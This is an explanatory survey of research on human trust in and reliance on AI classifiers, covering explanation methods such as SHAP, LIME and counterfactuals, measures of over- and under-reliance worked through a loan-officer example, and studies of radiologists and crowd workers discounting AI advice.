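# Trust in AI Decisions: Explanations, Reliance, Adoption and the Social Effects of Opaque Classifiers

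## Classifiers, explanations and the people who use them

Banks, hospitals and public agencies use machine-learning models called classifiers to sort cases into categories, such as good or bad credit risk, tumour or no tumour, and valid or suspect benefit claim. In many of these settings a person still reads the output and makes the decision, so the effect of the system depends on that person as well as on the model. Research on trust in AI decisions examines whether these people believe the output and act on it, and whether their employers keep the system. It also covers the people affected by the decisions, who may want to understand or challenge them. Much of the research concerns explanations, because the reasoning of many of the most accurate classifiers is hard for anyone to follow.

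### One loan application

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) trained a classifier on a public dataset of loan applications from 1970s Germany. One applicant wanted to repay over 48 months and had between 0 and 200 Deutsche Marks in a checking account. From those two facts and fifteen others, the model estimated a 0.70 probability that this person was a bad risk. The researchers had left out sex, age and foreign-worker status. The estimated probability is called a confidence score, and a threshold turns it into a label. The researchers set their threshold at 0.25, so 0.70 meant "refuse". This was a research exercise, but in a bank, a loan officer might see the label and score on a screen, consult the applicant's file and then decide whether to grant the loan.

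The choice of threshold affects how many errors of each kind a classifier makes. In credit scoring the "positive" category is the bad risk, so a false positive is an applicant who would have repaid but is refused a loan, and a false negative is one who gets the loan and defaults. Lowering the threshold means fewer defaults but more wrongful refusals. Someone with a score of 0.30 is refused at a threshold of 0.25 but gets the loan at 0.5. At 0.25 the German classifier refused 134 of the 200 applicants in the test set. This gave the researchers plenty of refusals to study, but few lenders would want to refuse so many applicants.

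Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, worked with 32,581 applications, about 22% of which ended in default. They chose a threshold of 0.362, using a statistical criterion that balances catching defaults against raising false alarms. They concluded that the position of the threshold mattered more to a lender's costs than the choice of model. They disregarded plain accuracy because a program that labels everyone a safe borrower is right 78% of the time on that data. A score of 0.70 can be read as a forecast that 70 out of 100 such applicants would default only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its scores match the actual frequencies. Pratama and Tseng's classifier missed the calibration standard they had set for it.

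A classifier is opaque when the people who use it, or who live with its results, cannot find out the reasons for an output. One cause is complexity. The German classifier is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, and nobody can follow that many branching paths at once. The loan officer cannot tell why the output is 0.70 rather than 0.20, and the people who built the model cannot tell by inspecting it. Another cause is secrecy. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) points out that organisations have an interest in withholding the details of their algorithms, to protect trade secrets and other people's privacy and to stop applicants from gaming the system. Even a one-page table of points would be opaque to applicants if the bank kept it secret. Publishing the random forest's code would end the secrecy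 but not reduce the complexity.

### Four explanations of the same refusal

The usual remedy is to leave the classifier unchanged and attach an explanation to each output. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, sorts the common forms by the question a user would ask: feature attribution for "why?", counterfactuals for "how do I get a different result?", and example-based explanations for "what else looks like this?". Narratives, a more recent form, put this kind of material into prose.

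Feature attribution shows how much each input pushed the score up or down. SHAP, the most widely used method, starts from the classifier's average score and divides the gap between that average and this applicant's score among the inputs:

score = average score + contribution of input 1 + … + contribution of input 17

Each contribution is the effect of one input, averaged over all combinations of the others. For the German applicant, the length of the loan counted most towards refusal, followed by the low checking balance, while credit history counted towards approval. A loan officer can compare that list with their own sense of what matters in a borrower.

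The list of contributions does not show how the score would change if an input changed, though readers tend to interpret it that way. If loan length added 0.1 to the score, a short loan would not necessarily take 0.1 off, because changing one input can change the contributions of the others. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which the contribution of age appears to rise with age across similar patients, yet raising one patient's age lowers the predicted risk.

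Attribution methods also disagree with one another. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which generates many altered copies of a case, collects the classifier's score for each, and fits a weighted sum of the inputs to those scores, giving the closest copies the most influence. The coefficients in that sum are the explanation. On Pratama and Tseng's loan data, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs, but the two rankings correlated too weakly to rule out chance. Pratama and Tseng conclude that an attribution provides evidence about a model but not an exact account of it.

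A counterfactual explanation states a change in the inputs that would have produced a different output. Wachter and colleagues, who proposed it for automated decisions, imagined telling an applicant with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have secured the loan. The German applicant might be told, "Had you asked for 18 months and held 500 marks in your account, you would have received the loan." These figures are invented, although approved applicants did ask for about 18 months on average. The explanation gives the applicant something to act on without requiring the bank to reveal how the model works.

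Many different changes could turn one refusal into an approval, and whoever runs the system chooses which of these counterfactuals to send. Wachter and colleagues define the ideal counterfactual as the smallest change that works, but add that several different ones may help more, since some changes are beyond a person's reach. The definition also holds every other input constant, although an applicant's other circumstances will change. Günther and colleagues give an example using a classifier trained on a related German dataset, where an applicant learns that 100 marks in savings would bring approval. For that model, the advice holds only while the applicant has no checking account, and a change of job may invalidate it. An applicant couldn't infer these limits from the counterfactual alone, so Günther and colleagues want providers to print them next to it.

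An example-based explanation shows the loan officer similar past cases alongside the present one. These might be borrowers A and B, who also wanted four years to repay, kept almost nothing in their accounts, and defaulted. *Interpretable Selective Learning in Credit Risk* (2022) contains a sample explanation like this for loan officers, in which A and B had good conventional credit scores but still failed to repay. Officers can use such cases much as they use their memory of former clients. But they do not learn how the method measured similarity or how many equally similar borrowers repaid in full, so they may mistake two defaults for a general pattern. The applicant gains less, because the cases don't show what to do differently.

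A narrative explanation is prose, now usually written by a language model. Van den Bulck and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the three largest SHAP values, the applicant's details and the averages for approved applicants. The text, addressed to the applicant, opens with the 70% figure, describes 48 months as "dramatically longer" than the average among approved applicants, then discusses the checking account and adds that credit history "actually worked in your favor". Anyone can read this explanation, but it covers only three of the seventeen inputs, and its comparison with other applicants came from the added averages. The SHAP values alone do not establish that 48 months counted against this person because other people asked for less. Fluent prose can also misstate the attributions it is based on. In one case that Pratama and Tseng checked, a small language model described three of four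 factors as raising the risk when the attributions had them lowering it.

### Who is involved, and what counts as trust

Each form of explanation is more useful to some readers than to others. The loan officer is the decision-maker, who receives the output and decides. The applicant is the decision subject. The bank is the deploying organisation, whose managers choose the system, set the threshold and write the rules on when an officer may overrule it. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), a paper from IBM, matches explanations to people in a loan system of this kind. The officer, who wants to check a recommendation, gets similar past applicants. The refused applicant gets a few factors to change. A bank executive, who cares little about any one case, gets a simplified model of the system's overall behaviour.

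The EU's AI Act also distinguishes between the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it. As Günther and colleagues set out, the provider of a high-risk system must give the deployer what it needs to interpret the output, and people affected by certain decisions can demand a clear and meaningful explanation. Credit scoring counts as high-risk. Under a 2026 amendment, the requirements on providers of stand-alone high-risk systems such as these apply from 2 December 2027.

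*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Much later research uses this definition, and researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour in a given case, such as when a loan officer sees "refuse" and refuses the loan. Adoption is the decision to start using the system and to keep using it. In a bank, the people who make that decision may never process a loan.

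An officer can trust the classifier and still not use it. Lee and See mention operators who trust a piece of automation but lack the time to engage it or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may have little trust in a system and have to rely on it anyway. If the bank required officers to follow the label unless a supervisor signed an exception, officers who distrusted the classifier would report low trust on a questionnaire, but the decision log would show near-total reliance. The log may also overstate reliance, since an officer who agrees with the label might have refused this applicant without any classifier.

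An officer relies on a classifier appropriately by recognizing which of its labels are correct, following those and rejecting the rest. Following a wrong label is over-reliance and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance, so more reliance is not in itself an improvement. Appropriate reliance is hard for an officer who sees only a score and a label, and this is the main practical argument for showing the officer more information.

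### From autopilots to explanations

These distinctions grew out of research on cockpits and control rooms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley classified the ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads operators to stop monitoring properly. Disuse is neglect, and false alarms commonly cause it, often because designers forget how rare the fault is. If one flight in a thousand has the fault, and the detector also sounds on 1% of healthy flights, crews hear about ten false alarms for every real one and learn to ignore them all. Designers and managers commit "abuse" when they automate a task without regard for the people left to run it. Lee and See connected misuse and disuse to trust. In their example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before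 running aground. In their example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See argued that trust should match what the machine can do. They told designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust", to show operators the system's past performance and to make its workings easier to follow. They also allowed that a simpler, less capable system might sometimes serve better than one nobody understands.

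Ribeiro and colleagues extended the argument to machine learning in the LIME paper. They started from the claim that people will not use a model or a prediction they do not trust. Trusting a prediction meant being willing to act on it, trusting a model meant expecting it to behave reasonably once deployed, and both depended on how well a person understood the model's behaviour. High accuracy on test data was not enough to justify trust. One of their classifiers, which separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, scored 94% on held-out posts but 57% on new web pages, because it relied on features unrelated to religion, such as the word "Posting". A reader who knows the subject can spot this problem in an explanation but not in an accuracy figure. In their best-known demonstration, 27 graduate students examined a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.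 Ten trusted it before they saw the explanations, and three did afterwards. The researchers had planted the flaw, and all the students had taken a course in machine learning, so the result is weak evidence of how users such as loan officers would respond to explanations.

In that experiment explanations lowered trust, and rightly, but people usually hoped for a more general benefit from them. Arya and colleagues described insight into a system's decision-making as a key component in fostering trust and confidence, and Haag observes that explanations are often presumed to be beneficial. The assumption was that explanations produce trust and that trust leads to good use. Both steps needed testing, because a convincing explanation can accompany a wrong label, and an officer who has come to trust the classifier may follow it on the applications where it errs.

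## How over-reliance and under-reliance are measured

Researchers need cases with known answers to find out whether a loan officer follows a classifier when it is wrong. A bank's records supply only some of these, because the bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. So researchers run experiments using past cases with known outcomes. They show people an AI's output for each case and record what they decide. The results depend heavily on when people see the output and how the researchers score their decisions.

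### When the advice appears

In a concurrent experiment, people see the case and the advice together and give one answer. This set-up is realistic because an officer with a label already on the screen works the same way. But as with a bank's decision log, researchers can't tell from a single answer whether someone followed the label or would have reached the same answer without it.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, ran into this problem while planning a fact-checking experiment. In an early version, people saw a claim, an AI verdict with an explanation, and two source documents, and had to say whether the claim was true. They often read the documents and ignored the AI, so agreement with its verdict would have been a poor measure of reliance. The researchers instead asked people whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, and limited them to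 five minutes per claim. This drew attention to the AI but made the answers harder to interpret, because people could choose "do more research" if they thought the AI was wrong or if they were merely unsure.

In a sequential experiment, people first answer alone, then see the advice and may revise their answer. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system. The difference between the two answers shows what the advice changed. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 used a sequential design and four used a concurrent one, with some using both.

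Asking people for a first answer can change their behaviour. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used the sequential design in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* and warn that people who have already worked through a case may stick to their own answer. If so, sequential experiments understate how often people would follow wrong advice, and overstate how often they would ignore good advice, if the advice were shown from the start. Researchers can instead predict each person's first answer with a model built from the answers people give without AI, but this is also an approximation.

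### One hundred cases, scored three ways

Suppose a loan officer and a classifier each judge 100 past applications, answering yes or no to whether each applicant would repay. In this invented example, both are right in 58 cases, only the classifier in 22, only the officer in 12, and neither in 8. Working separately, the officer is therefore right 70% of the time and the classifier 80%.

The officer then sees the classifier's answers. The officer switches to the right answer in 11 of the 22 cases where only the classifier was right, and keeps the right answer in 9 of the 12 where only the officer was right. Where the two agree, the officer changes nothing. Final accuracy is 58 + 11 + 9, or 78%. An officer who always knew which of the two to believe would reach 92%.

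Raees and Papangelis distinguish three views of how to score such results. They label the same 100 cases differently:

| Officer's first answer | Classifier | Final answer | Cases | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 58 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 11 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
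| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 11 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 9 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

The traditional view looks only at the advice and the final answer:

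over-reliance = wrong final answers where the AI was wrong ÷ all cases where the AI was wrong = 11 ÷ 20 = 55%

under-reliance = wrong final answers where the AI was right ÷ all cases where the AI was right = 11 ÷ 80 = 14%

These figures exaggerate the officer's gullibility, because 8 of the 11 supposed cases of over-reliance were mistakes the officer had already made before seeing the output. The advice turned a right answer into a wrong one only three times. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, say the main problem with the traditional view is that it doesn't include the person's answer before they see the advice. Schemmer and colleagues add that it matters ethically whether the AI led someone into an error or the person would have made it alone.

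The appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed, sets aside the 66 cases where officer and classifier agreed and scores the other 34 with two fractions, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = correct switches ÷ cases where only the AI was right = 11 ÷ 22 = 0.50

RSR = correct refusals to switch ÷ cases where only the person was right = 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75

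The diagnosis is now nearly the reverse, because the officer resists wrong output fairly well but fails to use half of the useful output. RAIR and RSR have to be reported together, since an officer who always switched to the AI's answer would score a perfect 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR.

They also show whether the officer adds anything to the classifier. Schemmer and colleagues derive the condition for beating the AI alone:

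RSR × cases where only the person was right > (1 − RAIR) × cases where only the AI was right

The left side is the number of AI errors the officer avoids, 0.75 × 12 = 9. The right side is the number of correct AI answers the officer rejects, 0.50 × 22 = 11. The officer therefore finishes two cases behind the AI, at 78% against 80%, and three more correct switches to the AI's answer would have put the officer ahead. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when the person and AI together outperform each of them alone, a standard that neither this officer nor the participants in their own experiment met.

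Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, proposed the dominance view, which concerns how strongly an AI sways human judgment. They call the harmful part automation bias, the tendency to favour automated suggestions and discount contrary information, and the useful part algorithm appreciation. Casolin and colleagues give the two formulas, both odds ratios, in which N is the total number of cases:

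detrimental algorithmic aversion = [missed switches ÷ (N − missed switches)] × [(N − correct switches) ÷ correct switches] = (11 ÷ 89) × (89 ÷ 11) = 1.0

automation bias = [wrong switches ÷ (N − wrong switches)] × [(N − correct refusals) ÷ correct refusals] = (3 ÷ 97) × (91 ÷ 9) = 0.31

An aversion score of 1.0 means that the officer ignored correct advice as often as they used it to fix a mistake. An automation bias score above 1 would mean that the officer usually followed wrong advice, whereas the score of 0.31 means they usually rejected it. These ratios use the same four counts as RAIR and RSR, so they mostly describe the same behaviour. Oddly, N includes cases where there was no disagreement. Excluding them lowers automation bias from 0.31 to 0.27, even though the officer's behaviour is the same. Of the 22 reviewed studies, two took the dominance view and ten took each of the others.

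Over-reliance has no fixed formula, so comparing rates between studies requires checking the denominator. In an appendix, Raees and Papangelis divide the switches from right to wrong by all initial disagreements, which gives this officer 3 ÷ 34, or 9%. Dividing the same three switches by the 12 cases where only the officer was right gives 25%. The traditional score was 55%.

### What agreement and switching leave out

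Many studies report simpler measures. The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's, here 80%. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer, here 14 ÷ 34, or 41%. Neither depends on which answers were correct. A second officer could also switch 14 times, but give up the right answer in all 12 cases where only the officer had it and gain a right answer in only 2. The agreement and switch rates would be the same, but final accuracy would be 60%. A third officer whose 14 switches all replaced a wrong answer with a right one would reach 84%.

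Weight of advice does the same job for numerical estimates:

weight of advice = change in the person's estimate ÷ distance between the first estimate and the advice

If an officer puts the risk of default at 20%, sees a classifier's estimate of 60% and moves to 30%, the weight on the advice is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. The weight measures how far the officer moved, but not whether moving was wise. It is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate. For yes/no answers it can only be 0 or 1, and its average over the disagreements is the switch rate.

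Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, developed measures of influence that go beyond agreement and applied them to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and 15,000 decisions. Alignment with the AI reached 81%. But clinicians making MRI decisions anchored heavily on their own first judgments, which reduced the AI's potential benefit. Agreement scores had not captured such differences.

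A score that accounts for correctness can still mislead if it merges the two kinds of error. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree (2026)*, an experiment on advice drawn from several kinds of input, explanations raised the overall appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not measurably depend on whether the advice was right. The paper cautions against reading the gain as a better ability to tell right advice from wrong. The loan officer could produce a similar gain by copying every output, which would raise accuracy from 78% to 80% but reduce RSR from 0.75 to zero.

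### Why a questionnaire cannot stand in for behaviour

Asking people how much they trust a system is easier than tracking their decisions, but their answers are not related closely enough to their behaviour to replace tracking it. In the final version of Warren and colleagues' experiment, 208 people each assessed eight claims and then filled in a trust questionnaire. Trust correlated at .425 with how often they had used the AI's prediction, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour (.425 squared).

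Participants answered the questionnaire after the task, so agreeing with the AI may have led them to report trust, rather than the other way around. The questionnaire also produced only one score per person, but whether reliance is appropriate varies from case to case. These participants used the AI's prediction 73% of the time when it was correct and 36% of the time when it was incorrect, a difference that a general trust score cannot show.

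The .425 correlation calls for some caution because Warren and colleagues also report the correlation separately for the experiment's three groups, and all three figures are negative (−.35, −.17 and −.35). The groups did not differ detectably in trust or in use of the AI, so combining them should not turn negative correlations into a clearly positive one. The most likely explanation is a sign error, and the accompanying text supports the positive figure.

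*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that reprints the experiment, relabels the questionnaire as a measure of "subjective reliance". The questionnaire recorded what people said about trusting and depending on the AI, so a reader who sees only the new label could mistake the .425 for a link between two kinds of behaviour.

Schemmer and colleagues found that an explanation changed people's behaviour but barely changed their stated trust. They asked 199 people to classify 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, showing them AI advice after their first answer. About half also saw an explanation that highlighted influential words. RAIR was 39% with the explanation and 30% without, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Average trust was 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale, so a study using only the trust questionnaire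 would have found no effect.

In the same experiment, people who reported more trust had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, meaning they followed more of both the good and the bad advice. Higher trust scores are therefore poor evidence that people are using a system well.

### Misplaced reliance and failure to tell cases apart

The loan officer's final result of 78% beats the officer's own 70% but not the classifier's 80%, which suggests that the officer should have followed the classifier more. But the traditional score suggests that the officer followed it too much. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point to published experiments with this contradiction. They resolve it by separating how often a person sides with the AI from how well the person chooses when to do so.

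They define the reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when the person and the AI disagree. The officer chose the classifier's answer in 14 of 34 disagreements, a reliance level of 41%. They compare this with the level of a rational decision-maker, who makes the best possible use of the case, the person's answer and the AI's answer. If that information always revealed who was right, a rational officer would side with the classifier in 22 of the 34 disagreements, or 65%, so by this definition the actual officer under-relies.

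The next step is to price the two failings. An officer who may switch only 14 times, but places every switch perfectly, would score 58 + 14 + 12, or 84%. That figure splits the officer's shortfall:

reliance loss = 92 − 84 = 8 points

discrimination loss = 84 − 78 = 6 points

To compare results across tasks, Guo and colleagues then divide each loss by the most a person and an AI could gain by working together, which here is the 12 points between the classifier's 80% and the ideal 92%. The officer's losses are then 0.67 and 0.50, which add up to more than 1 because the officer does worse than the classifier alone.

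Separating the two losses matters because their remedies differ. An officer who sides with the classifier too rarely may need to know how accurate it is overall, while one who sides with it at the wrong times needs help with individual cases. Guo and colleagues concede that a remedy for one loss will probably affect the other. Unlike RAIR and RSR, which weight all errors equally, their method can also weight errors differently. This suits lending, where a default and a lost customer rarely cost the same.

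The 92% ceiling is optimistic because it assumes that something in the file always shows whether the officer or the classifier is right. If the classifier's errors were unrelated to anything in the file, the best policy would be to copy the classifier every time, which would give 80% accuracy. The real ceiling usually lies between the two, and Guo and colleagues estimate upper and lower bounds for it from the data. The officer evidently had some basis for choosing when to switch, since 14 random switches would have produced an accuracy of about 74%.

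Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments and reached different explanations for the results. Bansal and colleagues had given people questions from a law-school admission test and suspected that explanations had not helped because people over-relied on the AI. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers, so the experiment was very unlikely to show people and AI together outperforming the AI alone.

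The third reanalysis used data from Fogliato and colleagues, who had asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some people saw the advice immediately and others saw it only after giving a first answer. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found that giving a first answer brought people closer to the ideal reliance level but made them slightly worse at telling cases apart, and these effects could easily cancel out in an accuracy figure. The finding also supports Schemmer and colleagues' concern that the sequential design changes the behaviour it is meant to measure.

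### Who took part, and what they were shown

Better formulas for measuring reliance cannot make up for unrepresentative participants. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, mostly crowd workers recruited online. The samples averaged about 309 people, but nearly half the studies set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven studies simulated the AI's advice instead of running a working model.

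It is hard to guess which way testing crowd workers instead of professionals biases the results. A loan officer can recognise some mistakes that a crowd worker would miss, but may also be quicker to dismiss a correct output that contradicts their experience. Participants in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment were right about 55% of the time before they saw any advice, on a task where guessing gives 50%, so they had little basis for judging when the AI was wrong.

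Researchers also tend to show people far more errors than a deployed system would make. Schemmer and colleagues' classifier was 86% accurate, but they chose reviews so that it was wrong on half of them, and Warren and colleagues likewise balanced correct and incorrect verdicts. Estimating RSR requires plenty of AI errors, but people who see errors half the time may be more watchful than an officer whose classifier is usually right. Most of the studies also treat each decision as a one-off, so they cannot show whether that officer would become more or less careful after months with the same system.

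## Why people ignore correct advice

The loan officer in the hundred-case example used only half of the classifier's corrections. Whether this was stubbornness depends on how much information the classifier had that the officer did not. Advice should carry a lot of weight when it adds new evidence and little when it repeats what the person has already seen.

### How much weight advice deserves

The calculation is easiest in odds. A 75% chance of disease is odds of 3 to 1, and a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the patient has the disease than if not. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

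Suppose a doctor starts from even odds. What the doctor sees on a scan favours disease 3 to 1, and the AI's evidence favours it 6 to 1. If the two are independent, both count in full:

1 × 3 × 6 = 18 to 1, or 95%

But the AI may have partly based its figure on the same shadow the doctor noticed. If the AI's evidence already includes all of the doctor's, the doctor's 3 adds nothing, and the right answer is 6 to 1, or 86%. A doctor who says 95% anyway has counted the shadow twice, a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

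People also discount advice. A doctor who gives the AI's evidence a quarter of its weight multiplies the odds by the fourth root of 6, about 1.57, instead of by 6. If the doctor also treats the evidence as independent, the result is 3 × 1.57, or about 4.7 to 1, which is 82%. If the evidence in fact overlaps completely, the correct answer is 86%, and discounting partly offsets the double-counting, which alone would have given 95%. If the evidence really is independent, 95% is correct, and discounting leaves the doctor well below it.

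Underweighting the AI's evidence doesn't change the diagnosis when the doctor and the AI agree. But suppose the doctor's odds are 3 to 1 in favour of disease and the AI has independent evidence of 6 to 1 against it. At full weight, that evidence lowers the odds to 1 to 2, and the doctor should drop the diagnosis. At a quarter of the weight, the odds fall only to 1.9 to 1 in favour, and the doctor keeps it. Changing this doctor's mind would take evidence stronger than 81 to 1, when anything above 3 to 1 should be enough.

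### Radiologists who used the AI and did not improve

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, looked for both mistakes in 227 professional radiologists. They recruited most of the radiologists through companies that read X-rays remotely for US healthcare providers, so the task was close to their normal work. The cases were chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. For each possible abnormality, the radiologists estimated its probability and said whether to treat or follow up.

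The radiologists all saw the X-ray, and the researchers varied whether they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI had learned only from X-rays, so the history gave the radiologists information the AI lacked. Most chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

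In the largest version of the experiment, 159 radiologists read different patients' cases under each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget the earlier ones. The remaining 35 read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it. The two smaller versions show how the same radiologist judged the same case with and without the AI's advice.

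The AI scored 0.85 on a standard scale of diagnostic accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. That was better than 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of a radiologist's estimate and the AI's would have scored 0.88, so using both could have improved accuracy. Clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, but the AI's predictions did not improve their average performance.

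The radiologists did use the AI's predictions, which closed about 18% of the average gap between their estimates and the AI's. Their estimates improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and got worse when it gave a probability in the middle of the range, and these effects cancelled out.

To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation that allows for both mistakes:

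log of final odds = b × log of the AI's likelihood ratio + d × log of the radiologist's own odds

Someone who used all the evidence correctly would have b and d equal to 1. In the best-fitting version, d was 0.88 and b was 0.26, so the radiologists gave the AI's prediction about a quarter of the correct weight. That version also assumed they treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

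Discounting alone could not have made anyone's decisions worse. A radiologist who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction, so any decision that changes will improve. Correlation neglect can move the radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose one patient in ten has some abnormality, and a radiologist who notices a suspicious shadow puts the chance at 40%. The AI's estimate, which accounts for that shadow and everything else the radiologist saw, is 30%. The radiologist should come down to 30%. But a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence sees that 30% is above the usual 10% and takes it as a further sign of disease. Giving that evidence a weight of 0.26 raises the radiologist's estimate to about 49%. These figures are invented, but the real radiologists made the same kind of error. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%,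 their estimates rose on average, whereas correct use of the evidence would have lowered them.

The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis, and the equation describes an average radiologist, though 48% of the sample improved with the AI. A poor opinion of the AI is unlikely to explain the low weight, since only 16% of the radiologists called it inaccurate in a closing survey. Carelessness from lack of a reward also seems unlikely, because a cash bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

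Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence properly, most patients should go either to a radiologist working alone or to the AI working alone, depending on the AI's prediction. Few would go to a radiologist assisted by AI, which is how hospitals normally use these products.

### When discounting the AI helps

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a general model from the same two mistakes in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. In their model, a person and an AI each hold a set of clues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person's awareness runs from 0, if they ignore the overlap, to 1, if they allow for it fully. Their trust is the weight they give the AI's evidence, with 1 as full weight. Kong and colleagues infer this weight from decisions, so it is closer to reliance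 than to the attitude that Lee and See defined.

A person who scores 1 on both never loses accuracy by seeing the AI's evidence. If a person has no awareness, the AI may make them less accurate, the two may do best together, or the AI may do best alone. The table applies the formulas of Kong and colleagues to someone who is right 76% of the time unaided. The percentages in the last three columns are the AI's own accuracy.

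| Overlap | Weight on the AI | AI does harm | Person and AI together do best | AI alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Full | Never | Below 82% | Above 82% |
| 50% | A quarter | Never | Below 78% | Above 78% |
| 90% | Full | Below 74% | 74% to 77% | Above 77% |
| 90% | A quarter | Below 62% | 62% to 76% | Above 76% |

Discounting advice protects people from a weak AI that mostly repeats what they know, because they double-count less of the shared information. But it also means they benefit less from a strong AI, so the AI needn't be as strong before it would do better alone. Kong and colleagues therefore reject the idea that full weight is always the right target. The protection is small in this example, though, because even with 90% overlap and full weight, the AI never lowers the person's accuracy by more than about one percentage point.

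Kong and colleagues then estimated the two numbers from ChatBench, an existing dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers answered alone, consulted either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. Across the 2,199 usable pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. Yet the estimated weight on the AI was 0.285, close to the figure for the radiologists.

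Even at a weight that low, the workers sided with GPT-4o in about 70% of disagreements. A simulated rule that weighed the workers' confidence against the AI's record on each question sided with it in 92%. If an AI gets a question right 95% of the time, the odds in favor of its answer are 19 to 1, and a weight of 0.285 reduces them to 2.3 to 1. This is enough to outweigh a worker's 60% confidence in another answer, but not 75% confidence.

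Following that rule would have raised the workers' accuracy with GPT-4o from 85.1% to 87.7%, still slightly below the 88.4% that GPT-4o scored alone. With Llama, the workers did about as well as the AI alone, and following the rule would have lowered their accuracy by 1.4 points. Kong and colleagues suggest that the workers could spot some of Llama's mistakes by reading its reasoning, which the rule doesn't use. Both models date from 2024, and people who discount today's much stronger models just as heavily would probably lose more accuracy.

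The 0.285 figure may overstate the workers' distrust. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by asking each model the same question up to 50 times and counting the correct answers. The workers saw only a conversation, not that count, so some of them may have given the AI too little weight because they couldn't tell how reliable it was on that question. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists did see the AI's probabilities, so their 0.26 is better evidence of discounting.

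Correlation neglect fitted the radiologists best, but the ChatBench data ruled out its extreme form, in which people completely ignore the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's. The difference may come from the tasks. A radiologist and an AI that study the same X-ray share a lot of evidence, whereas Kong and colleagues put the overlap at only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. With so little overlap, the data could not show how well the workers allowed for it.

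### Overconfidence and doubt

People sometimes discount advice because they think highly of their own answer. Psychologists have found that the people who are worst at a task tend to overestimate their performance the most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether such people also make poor use of AI. In the study, 249 participants answered difficult logic questions, each with four possible answers, then saw the AI's choice and could change their minds. The AI was right on four questions in every six. After each set of six, participants guessed how many they had got right.

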